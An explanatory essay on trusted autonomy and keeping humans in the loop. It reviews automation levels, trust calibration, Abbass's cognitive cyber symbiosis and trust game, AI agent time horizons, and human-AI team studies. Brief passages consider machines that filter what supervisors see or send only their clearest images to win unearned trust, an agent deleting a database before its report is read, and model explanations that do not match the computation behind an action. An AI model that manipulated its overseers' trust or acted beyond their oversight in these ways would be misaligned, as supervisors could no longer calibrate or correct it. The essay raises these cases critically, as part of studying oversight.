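# Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis: Open Problems in Keeping Humans in the Loop

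## What is trusted autonomy, and what does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

Trusted autonomy is a field of research on how people and self-directed machines can hand risky tasks to one another. Most of the practical work concerns machines that do a job while a person, the supervisor, watches and steps in if something goes wrong. Engineers and lawmakers often call this keeping a human in the loop, though the phrase covers several arrangements that have little in common.

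Suppose a ship's crew sends an uncrewed vehicle to the seabed to look for a lost flight recorder. Radio hardly travels through sea water, so a vehicle without a cable exchanges messages with the ship by sound, and each message takes about two seconds to cover three kilometres. Nobody can steer well with that delay, so the supervisor gives the vehicle a goal and a search area. The vehicle picks its own way round a ridge that is missing from the chart and chooses which two of a dozen sonar echoes to approach. Every few minutes it sends the ship its position and a coarse image, and from these the supervisor has to judge whether to let the search go on or call the vehicle back.

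### Automation and autonomy

If the vehicle only ran parallel lines at a set depth until its battery was low, that would be automation, in which a machine carries out a task in ways its designers fixed beforehand. The detour round the ridge takes some autonomy, which is a machine's freedom to choose how to pursue a task in conditions that nobody fully foresaw. A rough test is the kind of command the machine accepts. The survey *Trusted Autonomy and Cognitive Cyber Symbiosis* (Abbass, Petraki and colleagues, 2015) reports a distinction by Freed and colleagues between commands tied to times ("turn north after forty minutes") and commands that state a goal ("find the recorder").

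The line is blurred, and designers can move it. Freed and colleagues used the term "variable autonomy" for software that adjusts its own degree of automation. They listed several things that can vary: how complex a command the machine accepts, how many subsystems it controls, how much of its resources it may use, when it may override the supervisor, and when it may ask for information. Two vehicles with the same software can therefore differ considerably in autonomy, and a single vehicle's autonomy can also change with its location. Abbass and colleagues point out that a self-driving car has no autonomy to exercise in the ocean, however good its software.

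### Ten levels of automation, and what they leave out

The best-known attempt to measure how much a machine does for itself came from undersea work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Nobody at the time could build a robot that would do one-off jobs on the seabed alone, so the practical question was how much of the work to give a computer while a person kept the planning. Their scale has ten levels, in summary:

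1. The computer offers no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lays out the options.
3. It lays out the options and suggests one.
4. It picks an action, which the person may or may not carry out.
5. It picks an action and carries it out if the person approves.
6. It picks an action and gives the person plenty of time to stop it.
7. It does the whole job and always reports afterwards.
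8. It does the whole job and reports if the person asks.
9. It does the whole job and reports if it judges that the person should know.
10. It decides whether to do the job at all, and whether to report.

From level 7 upwards, the computer acts alone, and the levels differ mostly in what the person learns about its actions. These differences matter more for supervision than for automation, because people cannot correct actions they don't know about.

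The scale also included levels between fully manual and fully automated. According to *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), researchers had traditionally assigned each task either to a person or to a machine. They saw intermediate levels as a way to keep people involved in the work, so that those people would cope better when they had to take over.

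A single number still doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define automation as technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls processes. A machine can do any one of these without doing the others. The vehicle on the seabed may gather and sort its sonar data by itself but need the supervisor's approval before it grips anything. It would sit near the top of the scale for information and at level 5 for action, and an average would describe neither. A fire-and-forget missile is nearly the reverse, since a person chooses the target and the missile does the rest.

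A machine that only gathers information can still do harm. Even a person who approves every action has less control than it seems if the machine selects what that person sees. The vehicle sends the ship only two echoes out of a dozen. If one of the other ten came from the recorder, the supervisor will never have the chance to approve or refuse a closer look.

### In, on and out of the loop

A person is *in the loop* if the machine needs approval for each action, *on the loop* if the machine acts by itself while the person watches and can step in, and *out of the loop* if the person has no practical part in the decision. These terms correspond loosely to the ten levels. Level 5 is the standard case of a person in the loop, and level 6 is the standard case of a person on the loop. From level 7 upwards, the person is out of the loop for each action as it happens, though a supervisor who gets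 a report may still be able to stop the next one.

The word "practical" matters here. A stop button formally puts the supervisor on the ship on the loop, but if the vehicle is one second from striking the ridge and her command takes two seconds to arrive, she is out of the loop. She can be on the loop for one decision and out of it for the next, depending on how fast things happen and how much she knows, so you can't tell which she is from an organisation chart or a user manual.

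### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See introduce their subject with accidents that include the grounding of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. The crew had enough time to act, but they kept relying on the system after it had stopped being reliable.

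Explaining what went wrong requires distinguishing trust, trustworthiness and reliance, which people often conflate in everyday speech. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that another party, whether a person or a machine, will help one reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and one could come to harm. Trustworthiness is how far the machine deserves that trust for a given task in given conditions. Reliance is the act of depending on the machine. When the navigation system on the *Royal Majesty* failed, it became less trustworthy, but the crew relied on it as much as before. Lee and See also cite the opposite case of paper mill workers who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their benefit. Researchers call trust calibrated when it rises and falls with trustworthiness.

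Lee and See define trust as an attitude, but other definitions exist. The most cited when they wrote, by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, which is closer to an intention. Others treat it as the state of being at risk. Lee and See justify their choice with a model from social psychology: beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Circumstances often prevent that last step. A supervisor may trust an autopilot and still fly by hand because switching it on would take more time or effort than it saves. Workload and confidence in one's own skill also affect the choice. If trust is defined as behaviour, any change in use caused by these factors has to count as a change in trust.

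In the experiments, a log of how often people used a machine measures reliance, and a questionnaire about how they felt measures trust. The two measures are not interchangeable, and neither is evidence of how well the machine worked.

### Where the term "trusted autonomy" came from

Abbass and colleagues trace the term "trusted autonomy" to a magazine column about software, Huhns and Buell's *Trusted Autonomy* (2002). Its subject was internet agents, programs that would find information and negotiate services on the web for their owners. Huhns and Buell had in mind a social autonomy, in which an agent knows of other agents and cooperates with them but may refuse a request that would harm its own interests. They saw a natural tension here, because an agent that coordinates with others or keeps its promises gives up some of its independence.

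Their reason for bringing in trust was an argument about testing. Software was taking over longer and more complicated missions, and they gave as examples military planning and spacecraft that spend years away from human contact. Nobody can anticipate every situation that such a system will meet, so nobody can test it fully. People will then have to trust it, and they need "a principled basis for that trust." Huhns and Buell proposed three ingredients:

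- People should be able to understand the system, which for complex software means describing it at a high level, as a team member with a role.
- Someone has to manage how agents deal with one another. Security can establish who an agent is and what it may do, but trust concerns whether it will choose the right action from among those it has permission to take.
- Agents should have explicit ethics that people understand and endorse. Their example was a robotic tank that holds human life to be valuable and so would not roll over its own troops in its zeal to finish an assignment.

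The second of these has held up best. A program with valid credentials and full permission can still do something foolish or harmful with them, and no password check will catch it. The third was more of a hope. Huhns and Buell listed whether an explicit philosophy would help agents handle emergencies as an unresolved question.

Abbass and colleagues widened the idea in 2015 to cover any pairing of people and machines. They formally define trusted autonomy as a situation in which an autonomous agent "willingly becomes vulnerable by delegating a task" to another autonomous agent, or to itself. The delegation must be deliberate and must expose the delegator to harm. The agent receiving the task must at least be able to weigh it, accept it and communicate what it can do. The delegator need not be a person. A car that passes control back to its driver because it cannot read the road is also delegating,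 and it becomes vulnerable to the driver's failings. The same paper introduced cognitive cyber symbiosis, a model in which people and machines are nodes of one network and make decisions together.

Abbass and colleagues use a small game to make vulnerability precise. If the truster does not delegate, both sides get 0. If the truster delegates and the trustee does its part, the truster gains *G* and the trustee gets *Z*. If the trustee defects, the truster loses *R* and the trustee gets *W*, where *W* is larger than *Z*. The trustee's temptation to defect is *W* − *Z*. They call the game a social dilemma when *G* + *Z* is greater than *W*, meaning that the two sides together gain more when the trustee does its part than the trustee alone gets by defecting.

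If the trustee succeeds with probability *p*, delegating benefits the truster on average when the expected gain, *pG*, is greater than the expected loss, (1 − *p*)*R*. This happens when *p* is greater than *R*/(*G* + *R*). If the loss from a failure is nine times the gain from a success, the trustee has to succeed more than nine times in ten. The same machine can therefore be worth delegating to for one task and not for another, even if it works equally well on both. Abbass and colleagues make the related point that giving a low-risk task to a very trustworthy party shows little trust, because little is at stake.

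This account conflicts with Lee and See's. Abbass and colleagues hold that trust needs free will and a mutual understanding of what trust is. In their view, a person who depends on a machine with no such understanding has only confidence in its performance, and if it fails, the blame falls on the manufacturer. Read strictly, this means the crew of the *Royal Majesty* never trusted their navigation system. Abbass and colleagues soften the point by calling it a guiding principle and allowing that other researchers may see such cases as forms of trust.

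Lee and See's broader definition is more useful for most machines. A navigation system cannot choose to defect, and the ship runs aground whichever word we use. The narrower definition becomes more interesting for machines that can accept or decline a task and describe their own abilities, because those descriptions can be wrong or misleading.

### From the cockpit to the office

Machines of that kind are now in ordinary use. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. For example, a programmer describes a fault, and the agent reads the files, edits the code, runs the tests and reports back. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by their time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an agent should succeed with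 a given reliability, usually half the time. When Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and added much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Faisal's (2026) account of the update, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the newest models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Agents do worse where the work calls for judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

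The trend in time horizons is more certain than their exact lengths. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, redid the analysis to account for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

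A larger doubt is whether METR's chart reflects everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared an extrapolation of the chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolation gave a task length of 26.7 hours for September 2026, while Naam's ratios imply roughly 12 minutes for OpenAI's data and 9 for Google's. Part of the gap is probably because benchmarks need tasks that a program can mark right or wrong, and office work is messier.

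Both sets of figures leave a need for human supervisors. If Naam is right, agents fail often on real work and somebody has to catch the failures. If METR's longer horizons carry over to real work, a person can hand over several days' worth of work at once, but half of such attempts at the limit will fail, and finding out which half may take hours. Pilots and plant operators have had this kind of job for decades, with training and procedures built around it, but many office workers are now doing it without either.

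Three difficulties recur in all these settings. The first is trust. The supervisor has to rely on the machine about as much as its reliability warrants, usually without being able to inspect it. The second is shared understanding. A machine can competently pursue the wrong goal, and a supervisor can notice this only with situation awareness, a working grasp of what is happening and what will happen next. The third is time. The vehicle may hit the ridge before its warning reaches the ship, and an agent may delete a database before the programmer has read any of its report.

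## What was cognitive cyber symbiosis meant to be, and what did its authors leave unsolved?

Cognitive cyber symbiosis, or CoCyS, starts from the interaction between people and machines, whereas engineers usually build a machine first and then work out how a person will watch it. Abbass and colleagues thought that trust forms or breaks down in this interaction, and that most researchers had studied it only through a machine's existing screen or control panel. They define CoCyS as a cloud computing environment whose nodes represent people and machines, and also as a network whose members communicate "smoothly, seamlessly and naturally." One could try to build the first, but the second is an ideal. The 2015 paper contains a design and a long list of problems, but no experiment.

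### A network of relationships

Every node in the network, whether a person or a program, takes in information, processes it and acts. Each link is a relationship with its own context, which covers what each party may do, what the relationship is for and which values apply. Two nodes can have several links. Abbass and colleagues give the example of a mother who also manages the business where her child works.

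The supervisor of the seabed vehicle could likewise have separate links to it for the search and the recovery. During the search, the vehicle picks its own route. During recovery, when people are working close to the water under a moving crane, it should not move without permission. Software that represents only "the supervisor" and "the vehicle" would not capture this difference.

Abbass and colleagues treat the people in the network as computational machines, and they insist this is more than a metaphor. Their reason is practical, since a program can use a model of someone's trust or emotions only if the model is a calculation. They admit that such a calculation cannot match what people mean by these words. This is a major concession, because they also hold that a machine must understand trust before anyone can trust it.

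### Why people and machines lacked a "natural space"

Abbass and colleagues thought that a person and a machine had no "natural space", their term for a shared medium of communication. Two people have one when they use a common language to agree on what they are doing and why, as do two computers that exchange data in a common format. Touch screens had improved on the mouse because pointing with a finger comes easily to people, but the computer could not reply through the hand with signals that a person would understand. Abbass and colleagues saw the most promise in ordinary language and physical contact, such as a robot's handshake.

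A natural space needs a physical channel as well as a common language. The seabed vehicle could produce perfect English and still have only a slow acoustic link for sending it.

*Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) had already raised the complaint about language, suggesting that the difference between human and computer languages might be the most serious obstacle to a real partnership. Licklider observed that people give one another goals, while programmers had to give computers every step. He borrowed "symbiosis" from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot live without each other. In 1957 he tried to log his own working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparation, such as plotting graphs and converting other people's measurements into comparable form. He knew he had studied only himself, but he wanted computers to take over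 this work while people set the goals, formed the hypotheses and judged the results.

Licklider gave people and machines different kinds of work, whereas in CoCyS either party can delegate to the other, and all nodes have the same internal design. Licklider also expected the partnership to end, because he thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most tasks. He guessed that people would have about 15 years to use the symbiosis, but allowed that it could be 10 or 500.

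### The Cookie

Abbass and colleagues call the design of each node a Cookie (it has nothing to do with the files that websites leave in a browser). For a machine, a Cookie is software. For a person, it is a protocol for training them to think and act within the network. It has five jobs:

- It represents itself and everyone it deals with. The vehicle's Cookie would hold a model of its own battery and sonar, and another of the supervisor.
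- It reflects on its own record. After several false alarms over gravel, the vehicle should put less weight on its sonar there.
- It predicts what others will do and chooses actions that affect them. If the supervisor tends to call off a search after a long silence, the vehicle can report early.
- It manages interaction, which includes challenging itself and others to go beyond what they are used to. Abbass and colleagues believed that learning and prediction alone would never produce anything new.
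- It recalibrates its models during use, so that it does not have to wait for an engineer.

The third job is the most dangerous. Abbass and colleagues ask whether an agent could be smart enough to shape its surroundings "so that it becomes trusted", and they want an agent to act when others think it less trustworthy than it should be. Their research questions cover how to influence trust, but not when an agent should refrain from doing so. For example, a vehicle that sent the ship only its clearest sonar images would probably gain the supervisor's trust without deserving it.

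*Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence* (Abbass, 2019) later gave the Cookie a narrower role as the "e-cookie", a go-between that manages the relationship between a person and a separate AI system. When a chess program advises a player, for example, the e-cookie presents the advice in a form and at a pace the player can use, estimates the player's state from signals such as eye movements, and moves work between the two. If someone hacks the machine, the e-cookie transfers some of the machine's functions to the person, and if the person's identity changes suspiciously, it transfers functions from the person to the machine.

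Engineers could add a go-between to an existing system without rebuilding it, but people would then have to trust one more machine. Abbass accepts this and warns that if the go-between divides the work badly, people could come to distrust the AI system behind it.

### The trust game and a rule for delegating

The first version of Abbass and colleagues' trust game had only one adjustable number, *G*, which ranged from 0 to 1. If the trustee did its part, both sides gained *G*. If it defected, it gained 1 and the truster lost 1. The truster's temptation to trust was therefore *G*, and the trustee's temptation to defect was 1 − *G*, so anything that made trusting more attractive also made betrayal less attractive. In real delegation, the two temptations often rise together. For example, giving an accountant access to the company's bank account makes the accountant more useful but also makes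 it possible to steal more.

The final version therefore has the four separate payoffs described earlier. The right-hand column below adds numbers as an illustration.

| Outcome | Truster gets | Trustee gets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No trust | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| Trust honoured | *G* | *Z* | 4, 1 |
| Trust betrayed | −*R* | *W* | −16, 3 |

Abbass and colleagues give these payoffs but do not derive the earlier rule, which is to delegate when the probability *p* that the trustee honours the trust exceeds *R*/(*G* + *R*). That rule follows from the payoffs if the truster cares only about the average result.

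With *G* = 4 and *R* = 16, the threshold is 16/20, or 0.8. On average, the truster loses 1 point per delegation (3 − 4) if the trustee succeeds three times in four, and gains 2 points (3.6 − 1.6) if the trustee succeeds nine times in ten. The average is a poor guide if a single failure could sink the ship, and a cautious truster would want a higher threshold in that case.

The rule is only as reliable as the estimate of *p*. *A Review of Theoretical and Practical Challenges of Trusted Autonomy* (Abbass, Leu and Merrick, 2016) describes models that score each past interaction as 1 or 0 and define trust as the expected probability of success given that record. If the truster initially considers every value of *p* equally likely, the standard estimate after *s* successes and *f* failures is (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). After three successes and no failures, the estimate is exactly 0.8, and a fourth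 success raises it above the threshold. With one failure, it takes eight successes to exceed the threshold.

This assumes that the trustee behaves the same way from one job to the next. A swindler who is honest with small sums to get hold of a large one will pass the test easily, and so will a machine that has only had easy tasks.

The payoffs also create a problem that the formula does not show. Because *W* is larger than *Z*, a trustee that cares only about its own payoff will betray in a single encounter, and a truster who knows this should never delegate. Any reason to expect the trustee to honour the trust has to come from something other than these payoffs, such as conscience, reputation or a contract. A simple machine has neither these motives nor any temptation to betray, and it is hard to say what *Z* and *W* would be for a ship's navigation system.

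### Must a machine understand trust?

Abbass and colleagues prefer a strict definition of trust, in which the trustee must have its own concept of trust and the truster must have free will, because forced delegation is not an act of trust.

How strict the first demand is depends on what free will means. The 2016 review places free will last in a sequence of seven trust factors, starting with reliability, and describes it as the ability to decide at one's own discretion within the limits of social rules and dependence on others. A program that can turn down a task might meet that description, but nobody has a test for free will in any stronger sense.

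Many philosophers would say that the second demand is too weak. According to Ferrario (2025), philosophers have come to agree that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what that factor is. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) describes two candidates. For Annette Baier, it is the other party's good will, as distinct from their dependable habits. For Nickel and Vaesen, it is a judgment about what someone ought to do, rather than a prediction of what they will do. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that AI fails both kinds of test because it has no emotions and cannot be held responsible, so we can only rely on it. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) asks what it would mean to feel betrayed by your car. On these accounts, giving the car a computable model of trust would not help, because the car would still be unable to betray anyone.

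The rival view, which Lee and See's definition allows, is that trust in a machine is an expectation about its performance. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) bases this expectation on whether the technology can do the job, helps its users and behaves consistently. People can then rely on the technology while trusting its supplier in the fuller sense. This fits Abbass and colleagues' own remark that people blame the manufacturer when a machine fails.

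We can test the two views against the decision a supervisor has to make. The threshold depends on *p*, *G* and *R*, not on whether the machine understands trust, though that could still matter indirectly. Suppose half of a machine's jobs are easy and half are hard, and it succeeds at 90% of the easy ones and 60% of the hard ones. Its overall rate is 75%, so with a threshold of 80% the supervisor should keep all the work. If the machine can recognise the hard jobs and decline them, its rate on the rest is 90%, and she should hand those over. The gain comes from the machine's ability to recognise its own limits and refuse work, which requires neither free will nor any view about what trust is.

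The performance view therefore seems right about what supervisors need. Abbass and colleagues were right on the narrower point that a machine makes a better trustee if it can assess and report its own abilities. They concede that the distinction between trust and confidence is only a guide, which allows this reading.

Performance is harder to predict once machines learn. Abbass divides a truster's vulnerability into the trustee's capability, the opportunity the truster gives it, and the trustee's intent. A simple machine's intent is whatever its designers meant it to do, but a learning machine's intent can change through experience, so a good record gives less assurance of how it will perform in future.

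The autonomy that Abbass and colleagues require for trust may also make trust less deserved. Abbass, Scholz and Reid (2018), in *Foundations of Trusted Autonomy*, report a theorem by Bringsjord and Naveen that, under certain formal assumptions, an artificial agent that is both autonomous and creative will tend to be untrustworthy to a fully informed, rational observer. The result depends heavily on those assumptions, so it cannot settle how any particular system will behave. But it does count against the hope that more autonomy alone will produce a better partner.

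Some philosophers look for a position in between. Donati argues that full human trust is the wrong model for autonomous agents, but that dealings with them are morally more complicated than reliance on an inanimate object. Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*, place trustworthiness in a network of relations in which people still play a fundamental part, not in the technical artefact alone. This view is close to the CoCyS network and more useful than the demand for free will. For example, assessing only the navigation system or only the crew of the *Royal Majesty* would have missed the danger.

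### Fourteen open challenges

The 2015 paper ends with fourteen problems that its authors thought researchers had to solve before CoCyS could work on a large scale. They fall into five groups.

| Family | Challenges |
|---|---|
| Reading a new situation | Representing a new context; choosing indicators of success; managing uncertainty; analysing data without help |
| Knowing and explaining itself | Keeping an up-to-date model of itself; converting one kind of internal model into another; acting quickly while still being able to give reasons |
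| Working with others | Recognising when cooperation would pay; communicating smoothly |
| Handling trust | Weighing the risks of a decision to trust; influencing others and shaping the surroundings; thinking a negotiation through from the other side ("red teaming") |
| Staying correct | Recalibrating continuously; verifying and validating continuously |

Language models have eased communication the most. A programmer can describe a fault to an AI agent as she would to a colleague, and the agent can work out the steps itself. This largely closes Licklider's gap between giving goals and giving instructions, at least for work done on a computer.

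They have also made it easier to represent a new context. Abbass and colleagues wanted a Cookie to generate its own questions until it knew what a relationship was for and what it was allowed to do. An AI agent that joins a software project can read the documentation and ask about whatever is missing. It does worse with unwritten rules. If it is asked to clear out old files, it may not find out that the accounts department still uses one.

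Ordinary language has proved a less complete natural space than was hoped in the 2015 paper. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *AI as Part of Self*, point out that a language model can combine searching, selecting and explaining in one fluent answer. The user always has an explanation and may feel that she understands, but she can no longer check where it came from. The fluency can also make the system seem more authoritative than it is.

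Their remedy is a new version of symbiosis, in which a person and an AI system form one cognitive unit and regulate each other. People still set the goals and make the value judgments, while the AI finds patterns and combines information, a division close to the one Licklider proposed in 1960. They argue that older methods of supervision fail with AI agents because long, multi-step tasks disrupt the supervisor's role before she can recover it. That may well be true, but it also weakens the case for their remedy, because a person who cannot follow an agent well enough to supervise it will struggle to regulate it as a partner.

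Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework. They suggest mutual information as one measure, a statistic for how much one party's decisions reveal about the other's. On its own it could mislead badly, because a person who accepts every AI suggestion would score very high. They also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions depart from the AI's suggestions, which would help distinguish partnership from uncritical acceptance.

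Language models have done much less to improve machines' self-knowledge. To combine speed with explanation, Abbass and colleagues proposed using a neural network to choose actions and a separate store of explicit rules to explain them. The rules would be extracted from the network so that the two would agree. A language model can produce both the action and the reason, but the reason can be clear and plausible without describing the computation that led to the action. Self-assessment matters even more to a supervisor, because a machine that mistakes hard jobs for easy ones will accept jobs it should decline.

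Continuous validation is also unsolved. Abbass and colleagues asked whether something else must check the program that checks the machine. The only way out they saw was to accept that machines will make mistakes and keep those mistakes from becoming catastrophic, much as a car's body crumples to protect the passengers.

### Will people always have a part?

Abbass argues that even if researchers solved all fourteen problems, people would "always" take part in some of the decisions that govern AI, either in the loop or on it. His example is a self-driving car. When an obstacle suddenly appears, the car has to react by itself, because handing the decision to a person who cannot respond in time could be fatal. But a person still chooses the destination. Abbass reasons that an AI system serves some role in society, so it must have some relationship with people, and people will therefore keep an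 active part.

The last step does not follow, because having a relationship with a machine does not give a person a say in its decisions. Abbass himself describes an autonomous loan agent that collects information about a borrower, assesses the risk, sets the amount and authorises the loan. The borrower has a relationship with this agent but no say in the assessment. Someone at the bank presumably chose the lending policy, so a person is in the loop at that stage, but not at a stage where they would catch an unfair refusal.

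He also made a technical argument in 2019, that machines are a long way from working as equal members of a team and that negotiation takes so much computation that even a very intelligent AI would struggle to coordinate with other AIs. But people face the same mathematical difficulty and negotiate every day by settling for agreements that are good enough. Machines can do that too, so the difficulty does not guarantee people a role.

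Abbass's analysis of risk separates making sense of a situation, deciding what to do, being able to carry out the decision and having the authority to do so, and it considers who might hold each of these. In one combination, which his conclusion seems to exclude, the AI holds all four. He describes the person in that case as out of the loop and legal responsibility for the decision as unclear.

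## Can people's trust be matched to what a machine can do?

The rule for delegating in the trust game depends on *p*, the probability that the machine will succeed. Supervisors almost never know this probability, so they have to estimate it from what they have seen and heard of the machine, and revise it as the work goes on. A supervisor who trusts the machine more than its abilities justify will leave it alone when she should step in, while one who trusts it too little will do by hand what the machine would have done better.

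### Calibrated trust, misuse and disuse

In 1987 Muir proposed that people's trust in an automated aid could be too high or too low, and that designers should help bring it to the right level. Lee and See made this idea, calibrated trust, central to their 2004 review. They call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust.

Overtrust and distrust are attitudes, and the corresponding failures of behaviour are misuse, in which people rely on a machine when they shouldn't, and disuse, in which they reject a machine that would have helped them. Lee and See take both terms from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). The crew of the *Royal Majesty* misused their navigation system, and the paper mill workers who rejected automated controllers are an example of disuse. Lee and See also mention pilots who trusted an Airbus A320's autopilot and did not take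 manual control even as it crashed the aircraft.

A supervisor's trust can match a machine's average performance and still be of little use. Suppose the seabed vehicle identifies objects correctly 95% of the time over sand and 55% of the time over gravel. A supervisor who expects 75% everywhere is right on average if sand and gravel are equally common, but she will check too much over sand and too little over gravel. Lee and See call this poor resolution, which means that large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. They also want trust to be specific, so that it differs between a machine's functions and changes when the machine's performance changes.

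### What makes trust rise and fall

People learn to trust reliable machines more, but slowly. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked on grammar checking, travel planning and questions about pictures with a simulated AI system whose accuracy was fixed for each task. As results came in, people's estimates of that accuracy moved in the right direction, but at about half the rate prescribed by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. In the earlier example of a truster with no initial opinion, Bayes' rule raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.8 after three successes in a row. A person who moved half as far would be at 0.65.

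People also carried their estimates from one task to the next. Someone who finished a task with an estimate 10 points higher began the next one 3 to 4 points higher, although skill at grammar is weak evidence of skill at planning a trip. When people use one AI system for everything, their trust therefore has poor functional specificity almost by default.

Seeing a machine make errors can reduce people's trust in it more than the errors warrant. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three studies in which students at Cameron University used advice from an automated aid to decide whether slides of terrain showed a camouflaged soldier. The students initially expected the aid to be reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. To judge such an aid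 fairly, a student has to compare its errors with her own. An aid that makes half as many mistakes as she does is still worth following, but she may notice its mistakes more than the ones it would have helped her avoid.

Risk lowers trust as well. Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers with little or no experience of automated driving in a simulated car that kept its lane and speed by itself. The drivers could watch YouTube on a tablet but remained responsible for safety. Each made three motorway drives of about 15 minutes, and the researchers asked them eight times per drive to rate their current trust in the system from 1 to 7.

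The first drive took place in sunshine. The second had heavy rain, poor visibility and slight swerves by the car, and the researchers told the drivers that half their pay depended on how well they drove. (Everyone got the full amount in the end.)

| Average per driver | Low-risk drive | High-risk drive |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 7 | 5.72 | 3.77 |
| Times the driver took manual control | 1.32 | 3.32 |
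| Share of time looking at the video | 42% | 27% |

Trust and behaviour changed together, and in a sensible direction. But the design cannot show how much of the change came from risk, because the slight swerves were also evidence that the car was driving less well. All the drivers also did the low-risk drive first, though Ebinger and colleagues argue that this order should have worked against their result, since trust usually grows with use.

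In the third drive, the car failed twice, each time swerving into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Half the drivers experienced these failures early and half late. Trust fell by an average of 31% after an early failure and 35% after a late one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Previous studies had disagreed about whether early or late failures hurt trust more, and Ebinger and colleagues think the timing of the measurements explains much of the disagreement. A questionnaire at the end of a session comes soon after a late failure, whereas a total over the whole session includes more of the low ratings that follow an early one.

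Among drivers with early failures, trust was already rising ten seconds after the second failure ended, and it eventually recovered in full. Their attention to the road rose and then fell back. A full recovery of trust is good calibration if the fault was a passing glitch, but a car that has left its lane twice in a few minutes may well do it again, and the drivers knew nothing about the system's limits.

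People weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves, and researchers have long modelled them as handing over a task when they trust the machine more. Biswas and colleagues found that people's decisions to accept an AI system's output depended more on their beliefs about its accuracy than on their self-confidence. The comparison is reasonable, but it requires people to know how good they are at the task, and they often get little information about that.

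### Why agreement does not measure calibration

Experimenters often count how often people follow a machine's advice and use the count as a measure of trust or reliance. It can be badly misleading. Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant. Let *p* be the machine's accuracy, *a* the share of its right advice that the person follows and *b* the share of its wrong advice that she follows. She ends up with the right answer if she follows right advice or rejects wrong advice, so the pair's accuracy is

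*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*),

while the rate at which she agrees with the machine is *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*.

Suppose a machine is right 80% of the time (*p* = 0.8), and a person follows 90% of its right advice (*a* = 0.9) and 75% of its wrong advice (*b* = 0.75). She agrees with the machine 87% of the time (0.72 + 0.15), which seems well matched to its accuracy. But the pair is right only 77% of the time (0.72 + 0.05), so she would have done better to accept everything. Another person who followed all the right advice and 35% of the wrong advice would also agree with the machine 87% of the time, but she would be right 93% of the time.

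The pair beats the machine only if the person corrects more errors than she rejects right answers, that is, if (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*) > *p*(1 − *a*). This condition gets harder to meet as machines improve, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to reject. The table gives the largest share of right advice that she can reject before the pair does worse than the machine alone.

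| Machine's accuracy | If she catches half its errors | If she catches all its errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% | 25% |
| 90% | 5.6% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 2.6% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

When a machine is right 99% of the time, even a supervisor who catches every error does more harm than good if she wrongly overrules more than about one in a hundred of its correct answers.

The formula overestimates how well the person does when there are more than two options, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may still not pick the right one. It also counts all errors equally. If missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, a less accurate pair may still be the better choice.

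### Do people and machines together beat the better of the two?

On average, people and AI working together do worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each difference as Hedges' *g*, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. The combinations beat people alone by 0.64 but fell short of the better of the two by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

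The average covers a large split. When people were better than the AI system, the combination beat both by 0.46. When the AI system was better, the combination fell short of it by 0.54. One set of experiments in the data shows this clearly, because it used the same design and an AI system of the same accuracy for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
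| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

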